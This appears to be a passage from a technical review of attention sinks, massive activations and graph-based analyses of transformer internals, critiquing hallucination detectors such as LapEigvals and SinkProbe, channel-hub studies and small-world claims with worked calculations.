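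They then multiply the attention matrices of all layers. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the product is the weight of input token $j$ in the final representation of token $i$. As the number of layers $t$ grows, the weight of the first token approaches 1, and for every other token $j$ it is at most

$$C\,(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon)^t$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. By this bound, later tokens lose their influence faster. The result depends on softmax, which can make a visible token's weight small but never zero. A sliding window like Mistral's slows the convergence but does not change its end point. If the first $K$ tokens form a prefix that all tokens can see, the influence converges on those $K$ tokens together.

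Wu and colleagues connect these results with earlier observations of attention sinks. Models with sliding windows develop a sink at the first token of the text but not at the first token of each window, and models with a prefix develop sinks on all prefix tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that sinks arise naturally from the graph that the mask defines.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem. A sink is a large weight within a single layer, while the theorem is about a product over many layers. Uniform attention satisfies the theorem, yet it gives the first of 512 tokens only 1.3% of all attention. Mistral-7B is a counterexample among trained models. When Peng and colleagues removed its start token, it lost nearly all its sinks at the first position, although that position was still the centre node. Being a centre node explains why influence accumulates at the first token over many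 layers, but not why a head gives that token most of its attention.

Position encodings can also delay the drift. One kind, the decay mask, lowers an attention score by $m$ for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token $x$ places back, after $t$ layers, is then proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-xm}$$

The first factor is the number of paths between the two tokens, which grows with depth, and the second is the penalty for distance. The product peaks at about $x=t/(e^m-1)$. For example, with 32 layers and $m=0.1$, the peak lies about 300 tokens back, so the last token of a 512-token text would draw most heavily on the middle. The rotary encoding common in current models has a much weaker decay, so it counters the drift less.

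To test whether depth has this effect in trained networks, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the label of an item among eight labelled items. During training, the correct item was equally likely to be at any position. In the tests, the same item appeared twice with different labels, so only position could favour one label over the other. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly, whichever position encoding they used.

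Francesco Pappone gives a less formal version of the argument in *Attention sinks from the graph perspective*, an August 2025 blog post from Gladia Research Group. He plots successive powers of a causal attention matrix, in which the weight moves towards the earliest columns, and argues that gradients follow the same route during training. The post wrongly describes the matrix as nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero, but the drift towards the first token doesn't depend on this. A causal attention matrix is nilpotent only if no token attends to itself, and the post's mask lets tokens attend to themselves. Each row of a softmax matrix sums to 1, and so does each row of its powers, so no power can be zero.

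Qiu and colleagues' gated models had almost no sinks and performed slightly better than ordinary ones. This disproves Pappone's further inference that a causal transformer without sinks must have a flaw in how its tokens communicate and should perform worse.

### Residual connections slow the convergence

The theorem of Wu and colleagues leaves out residual connections. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) says these connections slow mixing between tokens because they reinforce each token's own representation after every round of attention.

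Attention rollout usually accounts for this by averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix. The walker then stays put half the time, so under uniform attention it takes an average of 15.6 steps instead of 7.8 to reach the first token from the last of 512. The first token is still the absorbing state, and 32 layers are still enough for most walks to reach it.

A real residual stream behaves differently from this average. Pappone writes the effect of $L$ simplified layers as

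$$X^{L}\approx\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(I+A^{\ell}B^{\ell}\right)X^{0}$$

where $X$ contains the hidden states, $B^{\ell}$ combines the value and output weights of layer $\ell$, and each factor acts on the result of the layer before it. Multiplied out, the product contains the original embeddings, every single-layer attention step and every longer chain of steps. The original embeddings never drop out, and a step from the sink can be very small because sink tokens tend to have short value vectors. A rollout score close to 1 for the first token therefore does not show that the model's output consists mainly of information from that token.

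### In bidirectional models, any hub is learned

Without a causal mask, an untrained model with uniform attention gives each of 512 tokens a weight of 1/512 in every row of the attention matrix. Each column then sums to 1, so no token is an absorbing state and a random walk visits all tokens equally often.

If one token in such a model receives 0.8 of the attention from every row, its received attention is again about 410, but all the excess over 1 comes from training. A long random walk spends 80% of its time at that token instead of all of it. The outlier patches in vision transformers are hubs of this kind, and so are the registers that can take their place. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data in which the answer was always at the beginning or the end. Without position encoding, a network with a causal mask was clearly biased towards the first position compared with one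 without a mask.

### Laplacian eigenvalues that contain no more than column averages

Some researchers use attention graphs to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or have no support in the prompt. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suspected that hallucinations go along with bottlenecks in the flow of information. Graph theorists often look for bottlenecks in the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, the degree matrix of a graph minus its adjacency matrix. In their method, LapEigvals, the degree of a token is the average attention it receives from all tokens that can attend to it:

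$$L=D-A,\qquad D_{ii}=\frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T}A_{ui}$$

Both matrices have only zeros above the diagonal, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries, so each eigenvalue of the Laplacian is $D_{ii}-A_{ii}$. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that $D_{ii}$ is the sink score, a standard measure of how strongly a token acts as a sink. Each eigenvalue is therefore a token's sink score minus its attention to itself, and does not measure paths, clusters or bottlenecks between groups of tokens.

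For the three-token matrix above, the values are:

| Token | Received attention | Sink score | Self-attention | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |

The 2026 paper prints $T-i$ as the divisor, which would be zero for the last token, so the example uses the 2025 definition.

In the example, the first token has by far the highest sink score but the lowest eigenvalue. Its eigenvalue can never be positive, because the mask fixes its self-attention at 1 and an average of attention weights cannot exceed 1. With 512 tokens and a sink weight of 0.8, the eigenvalue is −0.20. The last token's eigenvalue is always zero. A token has a positive eigenvalue only if later tokens attend to it more, on average, than it attends to itself.

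LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues of each head, so when it keeps only a few, it probably leaves out the first token in many heads. Yet in a test on trivia questions, five Laplacian eigenvalues per head worked better than 100 eigenvalues of the raw attention matrix. The useful signal may therefore lie mostly in weaker sinks later in the text, though this is a suspicion, not a published finding.

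### Sinks carry a signal about hallucination

The 2026 paper tests the sink scores on their own. Its detector, SinkProbe, sorts the scores within each head, keeps the highest few and feeds those from all heads and layers into a logistic regression, a simple classifier. The tests cover four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven sets of questions. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

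SinkProbe had the best score in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, usually by about 1%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are typical. HaluEvalQA and SQuADv2 contain general questions, and GSM8K and UMWP contain math word problems.

| Detector | HaluEvalQA | SQuADv2 | GSM8K | UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the attention matrix | 0.850 | 0.761 | 0.797 | 0.818 |
| LapEigvals | 0.878 | 0.785 | 0.826 | 0.834 |
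| Lookback Lens | 0.879 | 0.776 | 0.816 | 0.838 |
| Topological divergence | 0.881 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| SinkProbe | 0.890 | 0.798 | 0.824 | 0.879 |

Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between test runs, so they are weak evidence that SinkProbe is better. A more informative result is that column averages do about as well as methods that use topology or spectra, so much of what those methods detect may just be the concentration of attention on a few tokens.

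Sinks therefore carry some useful information. The first token may attract attention on every text, but how much each head gives it varies, and that variation helps to predict errors. Weaker sinks also help, as the detector performed markedly better when it kept between two and five sinks per head. The top sink was almost always in the prompt and was typically the start token. From the third rank on, sinks were increasingly likely to be in the model's own answer, especially in mathematical problems. Most were special tokens, spaces, punctuation marks or formatting rather than words with much meaning.

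The signal is also confined to a small part of each model. When Binkowski and colleagues made the classifier drop unnecessary features, it kept only 1% to 4% of the sink scores. In Llama-3.2-3B, the layers it relied on most tended to be those where the length of the attention output differed most between hallucinated and correct answers. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that the informative sinks are those with long value vectors, but they stress that the evidence is correlational and does not show that sinks cause hallucinations.

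Length is another possible explanation. Dahlem and colleagues ran models on ready-made correct and hallucinated answers and found that answer length alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval and 0.74 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions. Correcting for length lowered some detectors' scores by up to 0.28. These figures do not apply directly to SinkProbe, whose tests used answers the models generated themselves. But sink scores still depend on length, even after averaging. Under uniform attention, the first token's score is 0.052 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.013 in one of 512.

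The direction of the signal may also differ between datasets. Dahlem and colleagues measured conductance, which is low when a graph has a bottleneck between two parts. On HaluEval, 47.5% of the hallucinations were in the third of samples with the lowest conductance, while on MedHallu 45.1% were in the third with the highest. Errors were therefore associated with concentrated attention on HaluEval and with widely spread attention on MedHallu.

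### How other attention-graph methods depend on the sink

The attention score in LLM-Check, an earlier detector, is the average logarithm of the diagonal entries of the attention matrix. The first token's entry is always 1, so its logarithm is zero and contributes nothing directly. The first token still affects the score, because any token that puts 80% of its attention on the first token has a diagonal entry of at most 0.2.

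Lookback Lens compares the average attention that a new token gives to each prompt token with the average it gives to each token of the answer so far. If the answer's average is a small share of the sum of the two, this is meant to indicate that the model relies on the prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that a token gives 0.8 of its attention to the start token, 0.1 to the other 99 prompt tokens together and 0.1 to 20 answer tokens. The answer's share is then 0.36, but it rises to 0.83 if the start token is left out. A sink in the prompt can therefore make an answer look well grounded in the prompt.

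TOHA, the topological method that turns attention weights into distances, merges the prompt into a single node. Its score is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all answer tokens to that node. The 2026 paper argues that sinks are likely to be part of this tree. Suppose every answer token in a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink in the prompt. Each answer token is then 0.2 from the prompt and at least 0.8 from every other answer token. The shortest tree therefore connects each answer token directly to the prompt, and for 50 answer tokens the score is $50\times0.2=10$. In such a head, TOHA measures only how much attention does not go to the sink, and the relations between the answer tokens do not affect the score.

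HalluZig, another detector that the paper cites, uses zigzag persistence, which tracks how topological features appear and disappear over a sequence of graphs. A strong sink connects nearly all tokens in layer after layer, so some of the most persistent connections could come from the sink rather than the text. This is also a suspicion, not a published finding.

Dahlem and colleagues show a more general limit of spectral methods. Any measure computed from the singular values of an attention operator, or from the eigenvalues of its symmetrised version, stays the same when the matrix is transposed. Transposing reverses every edge, so a token that all others attend to becomes one that attends to all others. Only the second token could combine information from several sources, because it gathers values from every position, while the first sends its own value to every position. These measures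 give both graphs the same score.

LapEigvals, as defined, does not symmetrise the matrix, although Dahlem and colleagues count it among these methods because they think it does. In the three-token example, transposing the matrix and recomputing the degrees changes the eigenvalues from −0.17, −0.05 and 0 to 0, 0.30 and 0.13. The theorem does not cover TOHA, which does not use a spectrum, but TOHA discards direction from the start by making the graph undirected.

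Attention to the first token also affects measures of how asymmetric a graph is, so these measures do not solve the problem. Dahlem and colleagues define a coefficient that is 0 for a symmetric matrix and cannot exceed about 0.71 for causal attention that depends only on distance. They prove that if every later token gives at least a share $c$ of its attention to the first token, the coefficient is at least $c/2$ for a text of any length. If that share is 0.8, the coefficient is at least 0.4, whatever the text is about.

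Some of the structure in attention graphs goes beyond how much attention each token receives. Dahlem and colleagues compared real attention graphs with randomised ones that preserved every token's degree. After this correction, conductance barely separated hallucinated from correct answers (AUROC 0.51 to 0.57), so most of its signal had come from the degrees. The second singular value, which also depends on how tokens are paired, still reached 0.72 to 0.80.

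## How do a few outlier channels form an apparent rich club?

If several channels take extreme values at the same token, that one token can make the Pearson correlations between them high, even if the channels are unrelated in the rest of the text. Once an analyst removes the weak edges, these channels can look like hubs that form a rich club. If a graph instead compares tokens by the cosine similarity of their hidden states, a channel that is large at every token makes all tokens look alike.

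### One shared jump

Take two channels that vary independently over a text of $T$ tokens, each with a standard deviation of 1. At one token, say the first, both jump to $M$ standard deviations above their usual mean. In the formula for the Pearson correlation, the products at all other tokens roughly cancel, so the numerator is about $M^2$. Each sum of squares in the denominator is about $T+M^2$. The expected correlation is therefore about

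$$r\approx\frac{M^2}{T+M^2}$$

The table applies this to the range of text lengths that Zheng and colleagues use for their channel graphs. All calculations in this part and the next two are illustrative, not published results.

| Jump $M$ | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

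Without the jump, the expected correlation would be zero, and measured values over 512 tokens would vary by about 0.04 by chance. A jump of 10 standard deviations at a single token produces a correlation four times that size.

A massive activation of 2,000 in a channel whose typical magnitude is 0.2 is a jump of several thousand standard deviations, and two such channels would have a correlation above 0.9999. In LLaMA2-13B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only in channels 2100 and 4743 and only at the first token, which is the case the formula describes. When a later full stop also has massive activations, as in LLaMA2-7B, the correlation stays close to 1 because the ratio between the channels' values is nearly the same at both tokens.

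A channel's edges depend on how far it departs from its own usual range and whether other channels do so at the same token, not on how large its values are. Pearson correlation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a channel that hovers around 100 for the whole text is no more likely to be a hub than one that hovers around 0.

### Unequal jumps

Channels rarely jump by the same amount. If channel $i$ jumps by $M_i$, the expected correlation matrix is a product of one number per channel:

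$$a_{ij}\approx g_i\,g_j,\qquad g_i=\frac{M_i}{\sqrt{T+M_i^2}}$$

In a text of 512 tokens, $g$ is 0.13 for a jump of 3, 0.40 for a jump of 10 and 0.99 for a jump of 200. A channel that jumps by 200 therefore has a correlation of 0.40 with one that jumps by 10, but two channels that jump by 10 have a correlation of only 0.16. The strongest channels connect to one another and to many weaker ones. Downward jumps can change the signs of the correlations but not their sizes, and Zheng and colleagues sum absolute values.

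The strength of channel $i$ is then about $g_i(G-g_i)$, where $G$ is the sum of all the $g$ values. As long as at least three channels jump, a bigger jump always means a higher strength, so the hub ranking is the same as ranking channels by how far they jump at one token.

The massive channels become hubs only if many ordinary channels also shift at the same token. Suppose a layer has 896 channels, the width of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and three of them jump by 200 while the rest are unrelated. If the other 893 all jump by 3, each massive channel has a strength of about 119 and each ordinary channel about 34. If the other 893 don't jump, the strengths are about 34 and 32, a difference that would be easy to miss.

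In a real model, massive activations could also push a channel down the ranking. Ordinary channels have genuine correlations with one another, which add to their strength. A channel with a huge spike is practically flat everywhere else, so the spike hides any correlation it has with other channels in the rest of the text. Whether the channel moves up or down depends on how unusual the first token is in the ordinary channels.

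### What a degree-preserving null can and cannot question

The usual test for a rich club compares the graph with randomised versions that keep every node's degree. An apparent rich club created by one jump shared across the outlier channels can pass or fail this test, depending on the rest of the graph.

Suppose the correlations follow the product formula exactly, and an analyst keeps an edge wherever $g_ig_j$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Graph theorists call the result a threshold graph. To randomise it, one would replace two edges a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b, which is only allowed if the new edges don't exist yet. That would require

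$$g_ag_b>\theta,\quad g_cg_d>\theta,\quad g_ag_d\le\theta,\quad g_cg_b\le\theta$$

Multiplying the first two conditions gives $g_ag_bg_cg_d>\theta^2$, and multiplying the last two gives $g_ag_bg_cg_d\le\theta^2$. These can't both be true, so no swap is possible. Every "randomised" graph is therefore the original graph, and the normalised rich-club ratio is exactly 1.

For example, suppose 40 of 1,000 channels have $g=0.9$ and the rest have $g=0.3$. At 512 tokens, these values correspond to jumps of about 47 and 7. With a threshold of 0.25, the 40 channels connect to every other channel, while the other 960 connect only to those 40.

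Now suppose that the other 960 channels don't jump. The 40 still connect to one another, and the rest of the graph has random edges with a mean degree of 10. Each of the 40 then has a degree of about 49, and the degrees of all 1,000 nodes add up to about 11,560. A randomised graph joins any two of the 40 with a probability of about $49^2/11{,}560$, or 0.21, so the ratio is near 4.8. The ratio is slightly higher if the null model also forbids double edges.

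| Graph | Degree of the 40 | Degree of the others | Density among the 40 | Density in the null | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product matrix | 999 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clique on a random background | 49 | about 10 | 1 | 0.21 | 4.8 |

A ratio of 1 would lead a careful analyst to report no rich club, and a ratio of 4.8 would look like strong evidence for one, although a single token produced both. Neither ratio tests whether the 40 channels are genuine hubs. Testing their degrees requires a null model that changes the activations before the correlations are computed. Real correlation matrices contain noise, which makes some swaps possible, so a spike shared by all channels would give a ratio near 1 rather than exactly 1.

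### The precedent in brain research

Power and colleagues object that degree in brain correlation graphs partly reflects the size of a region's system, and simple arithmetic supports them. If regions correlate at 0.5 within their own system and not at all outside it, a region in a system of 60 has a strength of 29.5 and a region in a system of 15 has a strength of 7, though neither region links its system to any other. Forty channels that spike together similarly form a large system.

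Head movement in a brain scanner is an even closer parallel. It makes the signals of many regions jump at the same moment, so researchers often delete the data from those moments before computing correlations.

The participation coefficient, which many now prefer to degree, would not help here. In the product graph above, each of the 40 channels has edges to every other channel. If all the graph's channels fall into ten communities of equal size, each hub has a coefficient of 0.9, well within the "kinless" class. In the clique graph, if the 40 form one community and their other edges are spread over ten more, their coefficient is about 0.36, enough to class them as connectors. A channel that responds to one token can therefore look like a bridge between communities.

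### Stable hubs in language models

Zheng and colleagues have done the most extensive work on channel graphs, first released in June 2025 and revised in January 2026. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. In their graphs, a channel's degree is the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with all other channels in the layer.

Of the 50 channels with the highest degree, nearly 40 were among the hubs in every sample. (The paper gives the source of the samples as OpenWebText in one place and as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in another.) Zheng and colleagues compare this stable core to the brain's default network. The average graphs for ten academic subjects in Qwen2.5-0.5B were also similar, with every pair correlated above 0.9.

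The models' performance also depended on the hubs. When Zheng and colleagues set the top 1% of hubs to zero, accuracy on MMLU fell by between 45.4% and 69.8%. The first version of the paper also reported an experiment on GPT-2, in which zeroing high-degree channels raised perplexity by a factor of up to 263, far more than zeroing low-degree ones.

In separate experiments, small neural networks were trained to predict perplexity from the graph alone. Correlations between predicted and actual perplexity reached about 0.95 in Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and stayed above 0.71 when only the strongest 1% of edges were kept. Simple measures such as network density showed no clear relation to perplexity.

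The paper's correlation formula starts its sum at token 0. Neither the main text nor the appendices mention excluding the first token or treating massive activations separately, so any such step could only be in the released code.

### Are these hubs an artefact?

No published test has settled whether massive activations produce these hubs, but there are reasons to suspect they contribute. Zheng and colleagues used the middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B (layer 14 of 28) and of Qwen2.5 14B (layer 24 of 48). Massive activations are present at both layers, according to the block numbers that Sun, Canziani and colleagues report. In the 14B model, they arise at block 10 of 96 and don't begin to fade until block 90.

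Massive activations would also produce hubs that are stable across texts. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) found that the three most extreme channels stayed the same across ten unrelated passages. But they differed between training runs. Three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds had none of their top three channels in common. Which channels become extreme seems to be determined by chance early in training and then stay fixed. A hub that appears in every text may therefore be a channel that spikes at the first token of every text.

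The best evidence against the artefact explanation comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found that zeroing channels chosen by degree did more harm than zeroing channels chosen by activation. A ranking by activation should pick up the massive channels first, so if the hubs were only those channels, zeroing either set should do similar damage. Ranking by degree evidently identifies other channels that matter to the model's performance. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text, zeroing the top 1% of channels by degree again did the most damage to object counting, although zeroing those with the highest activation also did far more damage than zeroing random ones.

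The damage doesn't show that the hubs integrate information, though, because setting a channel to zero also removes any constant value that later layers rely on. A model's performance can depend heavily on such a constant, as OpenCLIP's reliance on its outlier patches suggests.

The number of hubs doesn't fit a simple version of the artefact explanation either. Most models have only a handful of massive channels, so to fill a list of 40 stable hubs, dozens of other channels would have to make smaller jumps at the same tokens, which is possible. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that GPT-2 Medium has outlier channels with high values at all positions and the highest values at the first.

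Massive activations can occur at many tokens, not just the first. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them in every token's representation in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model for text, images and sound, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that channels 458 and 2570 are large across a wide range of tokens. Adding a constant to a channel doesn't change its Pearson correlations, so only the first token's excess over the other tokens would matter. Suppose a channel averages 100 at the other tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. If it reaches 3,000 at the first token, it rises 290 standard deviations above that average. If it reaches only 150, it rises 5, and the first token contributes little to the correlation.

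The artefact explanation would be easy to check on named channels, because the massive channels of GPT-2 are known and those of LLaVA-1.5-7B are the same two as in LLaMA2-7B. The explanation would have strong support if these channels were among the hubs and the rest of the hub list changed when the first token was left out. If the list stayed the same, one shared token could not be the cause.

### Predicting perplexity is a separate claim

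Even if the hubs are an artefact, the link between graphs and perplexity could be real. In Pythia models, Zheng and colleagues could predict perplexity to some degree after only 8 training steps. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, the most extreme channels of Pythia-410m don't settle until around step 4,000. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain the early signal.

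The graphs also contain information about content. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a simple classifier identified the subject of a question 9.39% better on average from the graph than from the activations. The average graphs for mathematics, physics and engineering had correlations above 0.98 with one another, but below 0.95 with the graph for law.

Text length may be a confounder, because it affects the graph's correlations in at least two ways. The average size of a chance correlation falls from about 0.05 at 256 tokens to 0.025 at 1,024, and the correlation due to a shared jump of 10 falls from 0.28 to 0.09. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity, because the model has more context for each prediction. A network could therefore predict some of the variation in perplexity from length alone. This is a suspicion rather than a published finding. It could be tested with a baseline that uses only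 the number of tokens.

### Hubs in vision-language models

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models*, applied the same method to models that take images and text together. They built one graph from all tokens, one from the image tokens and one from the text tokens. The hubs of the all-token graph recurred across samples more reliably than the hubs of the other two graphs, and more reliably than the channels with the highest activation. They conclude that multimodal processing is organised around a small set of recurring hubs.

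A difference between the two kinds of token could produce the same pattern. Suppose a share $f$ of the tokens are image tokens, and the average value of two otherwise unrelated channels differs by $D$ standard deviations between image and text. Their expected correlation over all tokens is then

$$r\approx\frac{f(1-f)D^2}{1+f(1-f)D^2}$$

If half the tokens are image tokens, two channels can reach a correlation of 0.5 when their values each differ by two standard deviations between image and text tokens. A jump at a single token in a text of 512 tokens would have to be about 23 standard deviations to produce the same correlation. The correlation caused by the image-text difference disappears within the image tokens or the text tokens alone. A channel that only marks whether a token comes from the image could therefore be a stable hub of the joint graph without combining image and text information.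 Nobody appears to have tested this either.

The difference between image and text tokens would also explain the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B better than massive activations do, because it exists as soon as the tokens enter the network. When He and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of hubs, this model was most sensitive at layer 0. In the related text-only Qwen2.5 7B, massive activations don't arise until the fourth and fifth layers, so they are an unlikely cause of hubs at layer 0. InternVL3-1B was most sensitive around layer 11, where massive activations could still be the cause.

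He and colleagues also changed hubs directly, scaling five channels in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and one in InternVL3-1B. Performance fell whether they scaled the values up or down. They then took the strongest pair of channels and replaced one channel's values with its partner's. This did little harm, while values with the opposite sign did the most. These tests show that the channels and the sign of their relationship matter. But two channels that mark the same tokens would also be interchangeable, and later layers could be just as sensitive to a change in a constant, so the experiments don't establish whether the channels are integrative hubs or markers.

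Massive activations in such models can affect more than one token. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that some image tokens spike in the same channels as the start token, and that training on images leaves the original language model's massive channels unchanged. It lists these channels for several models, but not for the two whose hubs He and colleagues name.

### Cosine graphs of tokens

Other researchers take tokens as nodes and connect two tokens if their hidden states point in a similar direction. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

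$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Unlike Pearson correlation between channels, cosine similarity between tokens doesn't subtract each channel's mean, so a channel with the same large value at every token adds a large positive term to every pair's dot product. If one of $d$ channels has the constant value $c$ and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the expected similarity of any two tokens is about $c^2/(c^2+d)$. With 768 channels, that is 0.5 for $c=28$, 0.81 for $c=57$ and 0.9 for $c=83$. The constant channel can therefore push nearly every pair over a threshold, even though it doesn't distinguish one token from another.

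Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few channels can dominate the similarity between token representations in four earlier models, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They split the average similarity of 500,000 random token pairs into the contributions of single channels. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 channels supplied 97% of the average similarity of 0.885. In two layers of XLNet, one channel supplied more than 99%.

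Timkey and van Schijndel called these outlier channels rogue dimensions. Some of them determined which tokens were similar, as well as how similar tokens were on average. When they removed a single channel from layer 11 of BERT, similarities computed from the remaining 767 channels explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original similarities. A graph built from cosine similarities in that layer would therefore have mostly different edges without that channel.

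The rogue dimensions had much less influence on the models' predictions than on similarities between words. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions. After Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each channel, similarities between words agreed better with human ratings in almost all layers, because a few channels no longer hid information that the representations already contained.

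A sink token with massive activations resembles other such tokens but need not resemble ordinary ones. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average similarity between tokens at the first position of different texts was above 0.99. Between tokens at other positions, it was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. In LLaMA2-7B, a sink token whose only large value is 2,000 would have a similarity of only about 0.016 to an ordinary token whose 4,096 values all have a size of 0.2. The first token can thus be the largest hub in an attention graph and have no edges in a cosine graph of the same text. If the massive channels are also large at ordinary tokens, the sink connects to those tokens in the cosine graph too.

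Points near the mean of a dataset also tend to become hubs in similarity graphs, an effect known as hubness. The average squared distance from a point $x$ to the dataset is $\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2$ plus the dataset's total variance, where $\mu$ is the mean, so points near the mean are closer to everything on average. In high dimensions, where distances differ little, this small advantage can make such a point one of the nearest neighbours of very many others. Researchers disagree about whether high dimension itself or the uneven density of the data causes hubness.

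In cosine graphs, similarly, a token's average similarity to the others depends on how closely it points in the average direction. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that the mean hidden state concentrates on the massive channels in models where massive activations are strong. The best-connected token may then be the one with the largest share of its length in those channels. It would be a hub because it is generic, rather than because it brings different things together.

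### A small world without a random baseline

In *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, Sayeedi (2026) builds graphs from hidden states because attention sinks distort attention graphs. The study connects two tokens when the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeds a threshold. It then counts the steps between the two words in a text that a separate language model rates as least related. The main experiment uses 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 150 to 300 tokens.

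In layer 2, almost no pairs had a path between them. The table gives the share of connected pairs and the average number of steps for two deep layers.

| Threshold | Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 24 | Phi-3-Mini, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% | 12.3%, 4.93 steps |
| 0.81 | 7.5%, 4.93 steps | 42.0%, 3.60 steps |
| 0.75 | 48.5%, 4.34 steps | 64.2%, 2.16 steps |

The evidence doesn't support either of Sayeedi's conclusions, that deep layers form small-world networks and that the change is an abrupt phase transition. Sayeedi defines small worlds by high clustering and short paths but doesn't measure clustering or compare the paths with those in a random graph.

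Short paths are easy to get in graphs of this size. A random graph with 225 nodes and three edges per node has an average path of about 4.9 steps, the same as Qwen2.5-1.5B at a threshold of 0.81. The average also leaves out pairs without a path. The share of connected pairs in that model rises without a sudden jump as the threshold falls, from 7.5% at 0.81 to 15.5%, 30.0% and 48.5% at the next three thresholds.

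The study doesn't control for outlier channels either, although at least one of its two models has extreme ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that models with such values in their middle layers need only one or two components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance there. A shared component that grows with depth would raise the similarity of all tokens in later layers, which is what Sayeedi observed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if a constant channel had lifted all pairs over the threshold, most paths would have a single step, and they had three to five.

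The results also contradict one another. For layer 24 of Qwen2.5-1.5B at a threshold of 0.81, the share of connected pairs is 7.5% in one table and 92.4% in another. A larger distance between the two words doesn't explain the gap, because the share is 88.6% in a further table for words at least 250 tokens apart. The figures 92.4% and 3.42 steps also appear together again for a different dataset, in a test of hallucination detection.

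In that test, the study looks for a path between an entity in a source document and the corresponding entity in the model's answer. It finds one for 92.4% of answers when the document contains the answer, and for 14.8% when it doesn't. A detector based on these paths reached an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.74 for perplexity and 0.68 for a measure of word overlap. But when a document contains the answer, the model can often repeat the entity word for word, and two occurrences of the same name are likely to have similar hidden states. The paths may therefore only reflect repeated names, and the overlap measure doesn't rule this out because it covers the whole response. A fairer comparison would use both right and wrong answers, but only those whose entity appears in the document.

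## Are graphs of attention heads and experts affected too?

Graphs of attention heads and experts could be affected too, although no study appears to have tested this. Their nodes are heads or experts, so a sink token or outlier channel can't be a hub, but sinks could still distort the edges. The amount of attention a head gives to the sink affects the norm of its output vector, which several studies use to measure the head's activity. Heads whose attention to the sink rises and falls together may therefore look coupled even if they exchange no information.

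### A switch that many heads could share

A head's output at token $i$ splits into a part from the sink token $s$ and a part from all other tokens:

$$o_i=A_{is}v_s+(1-A_{is})\,u_i,\qquad u_i=\sum_{j\neq s}\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{is}}\,v_j$$

Here $u_i$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in models with ordinary attention, and that setting it exactly to zero costs almost no performance. The first part therefore nearly vanishes, which leaves

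$$\lVert o_i\rVert\approx(1-A_{is})\,\lVert u_i\rVert$$

The factor $1-A_{is}$ works like a gate. If the sink's share of attention falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the head's output becomes five times as long, even if the head divides the rest of its attention in the same proportions.

Each head has its own gate, but all heads in a layer compute their queries from the same hidden state. A feature that many tokens share, such as being punctuation, could therefore open or close many gates at once. This is a hypothesis, not a published finding. Fu and colleagues report each head's average gate, but these averages don't show whether different heads' gates vary together from token to token.

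The size of the effect depends on how much the gates vary. Suppose two heads attend to unrelated content, so the lengths of their $u_i$ vary independently by about 20%, but both gates switch between 0.1 and 0.5 at the same tokens, with half the tokens at each setting. The logarithms of the two output lengths then have a correlation of 0.94. If the gates switch only between 0.10 and 0.12, the correlation is 0.17.

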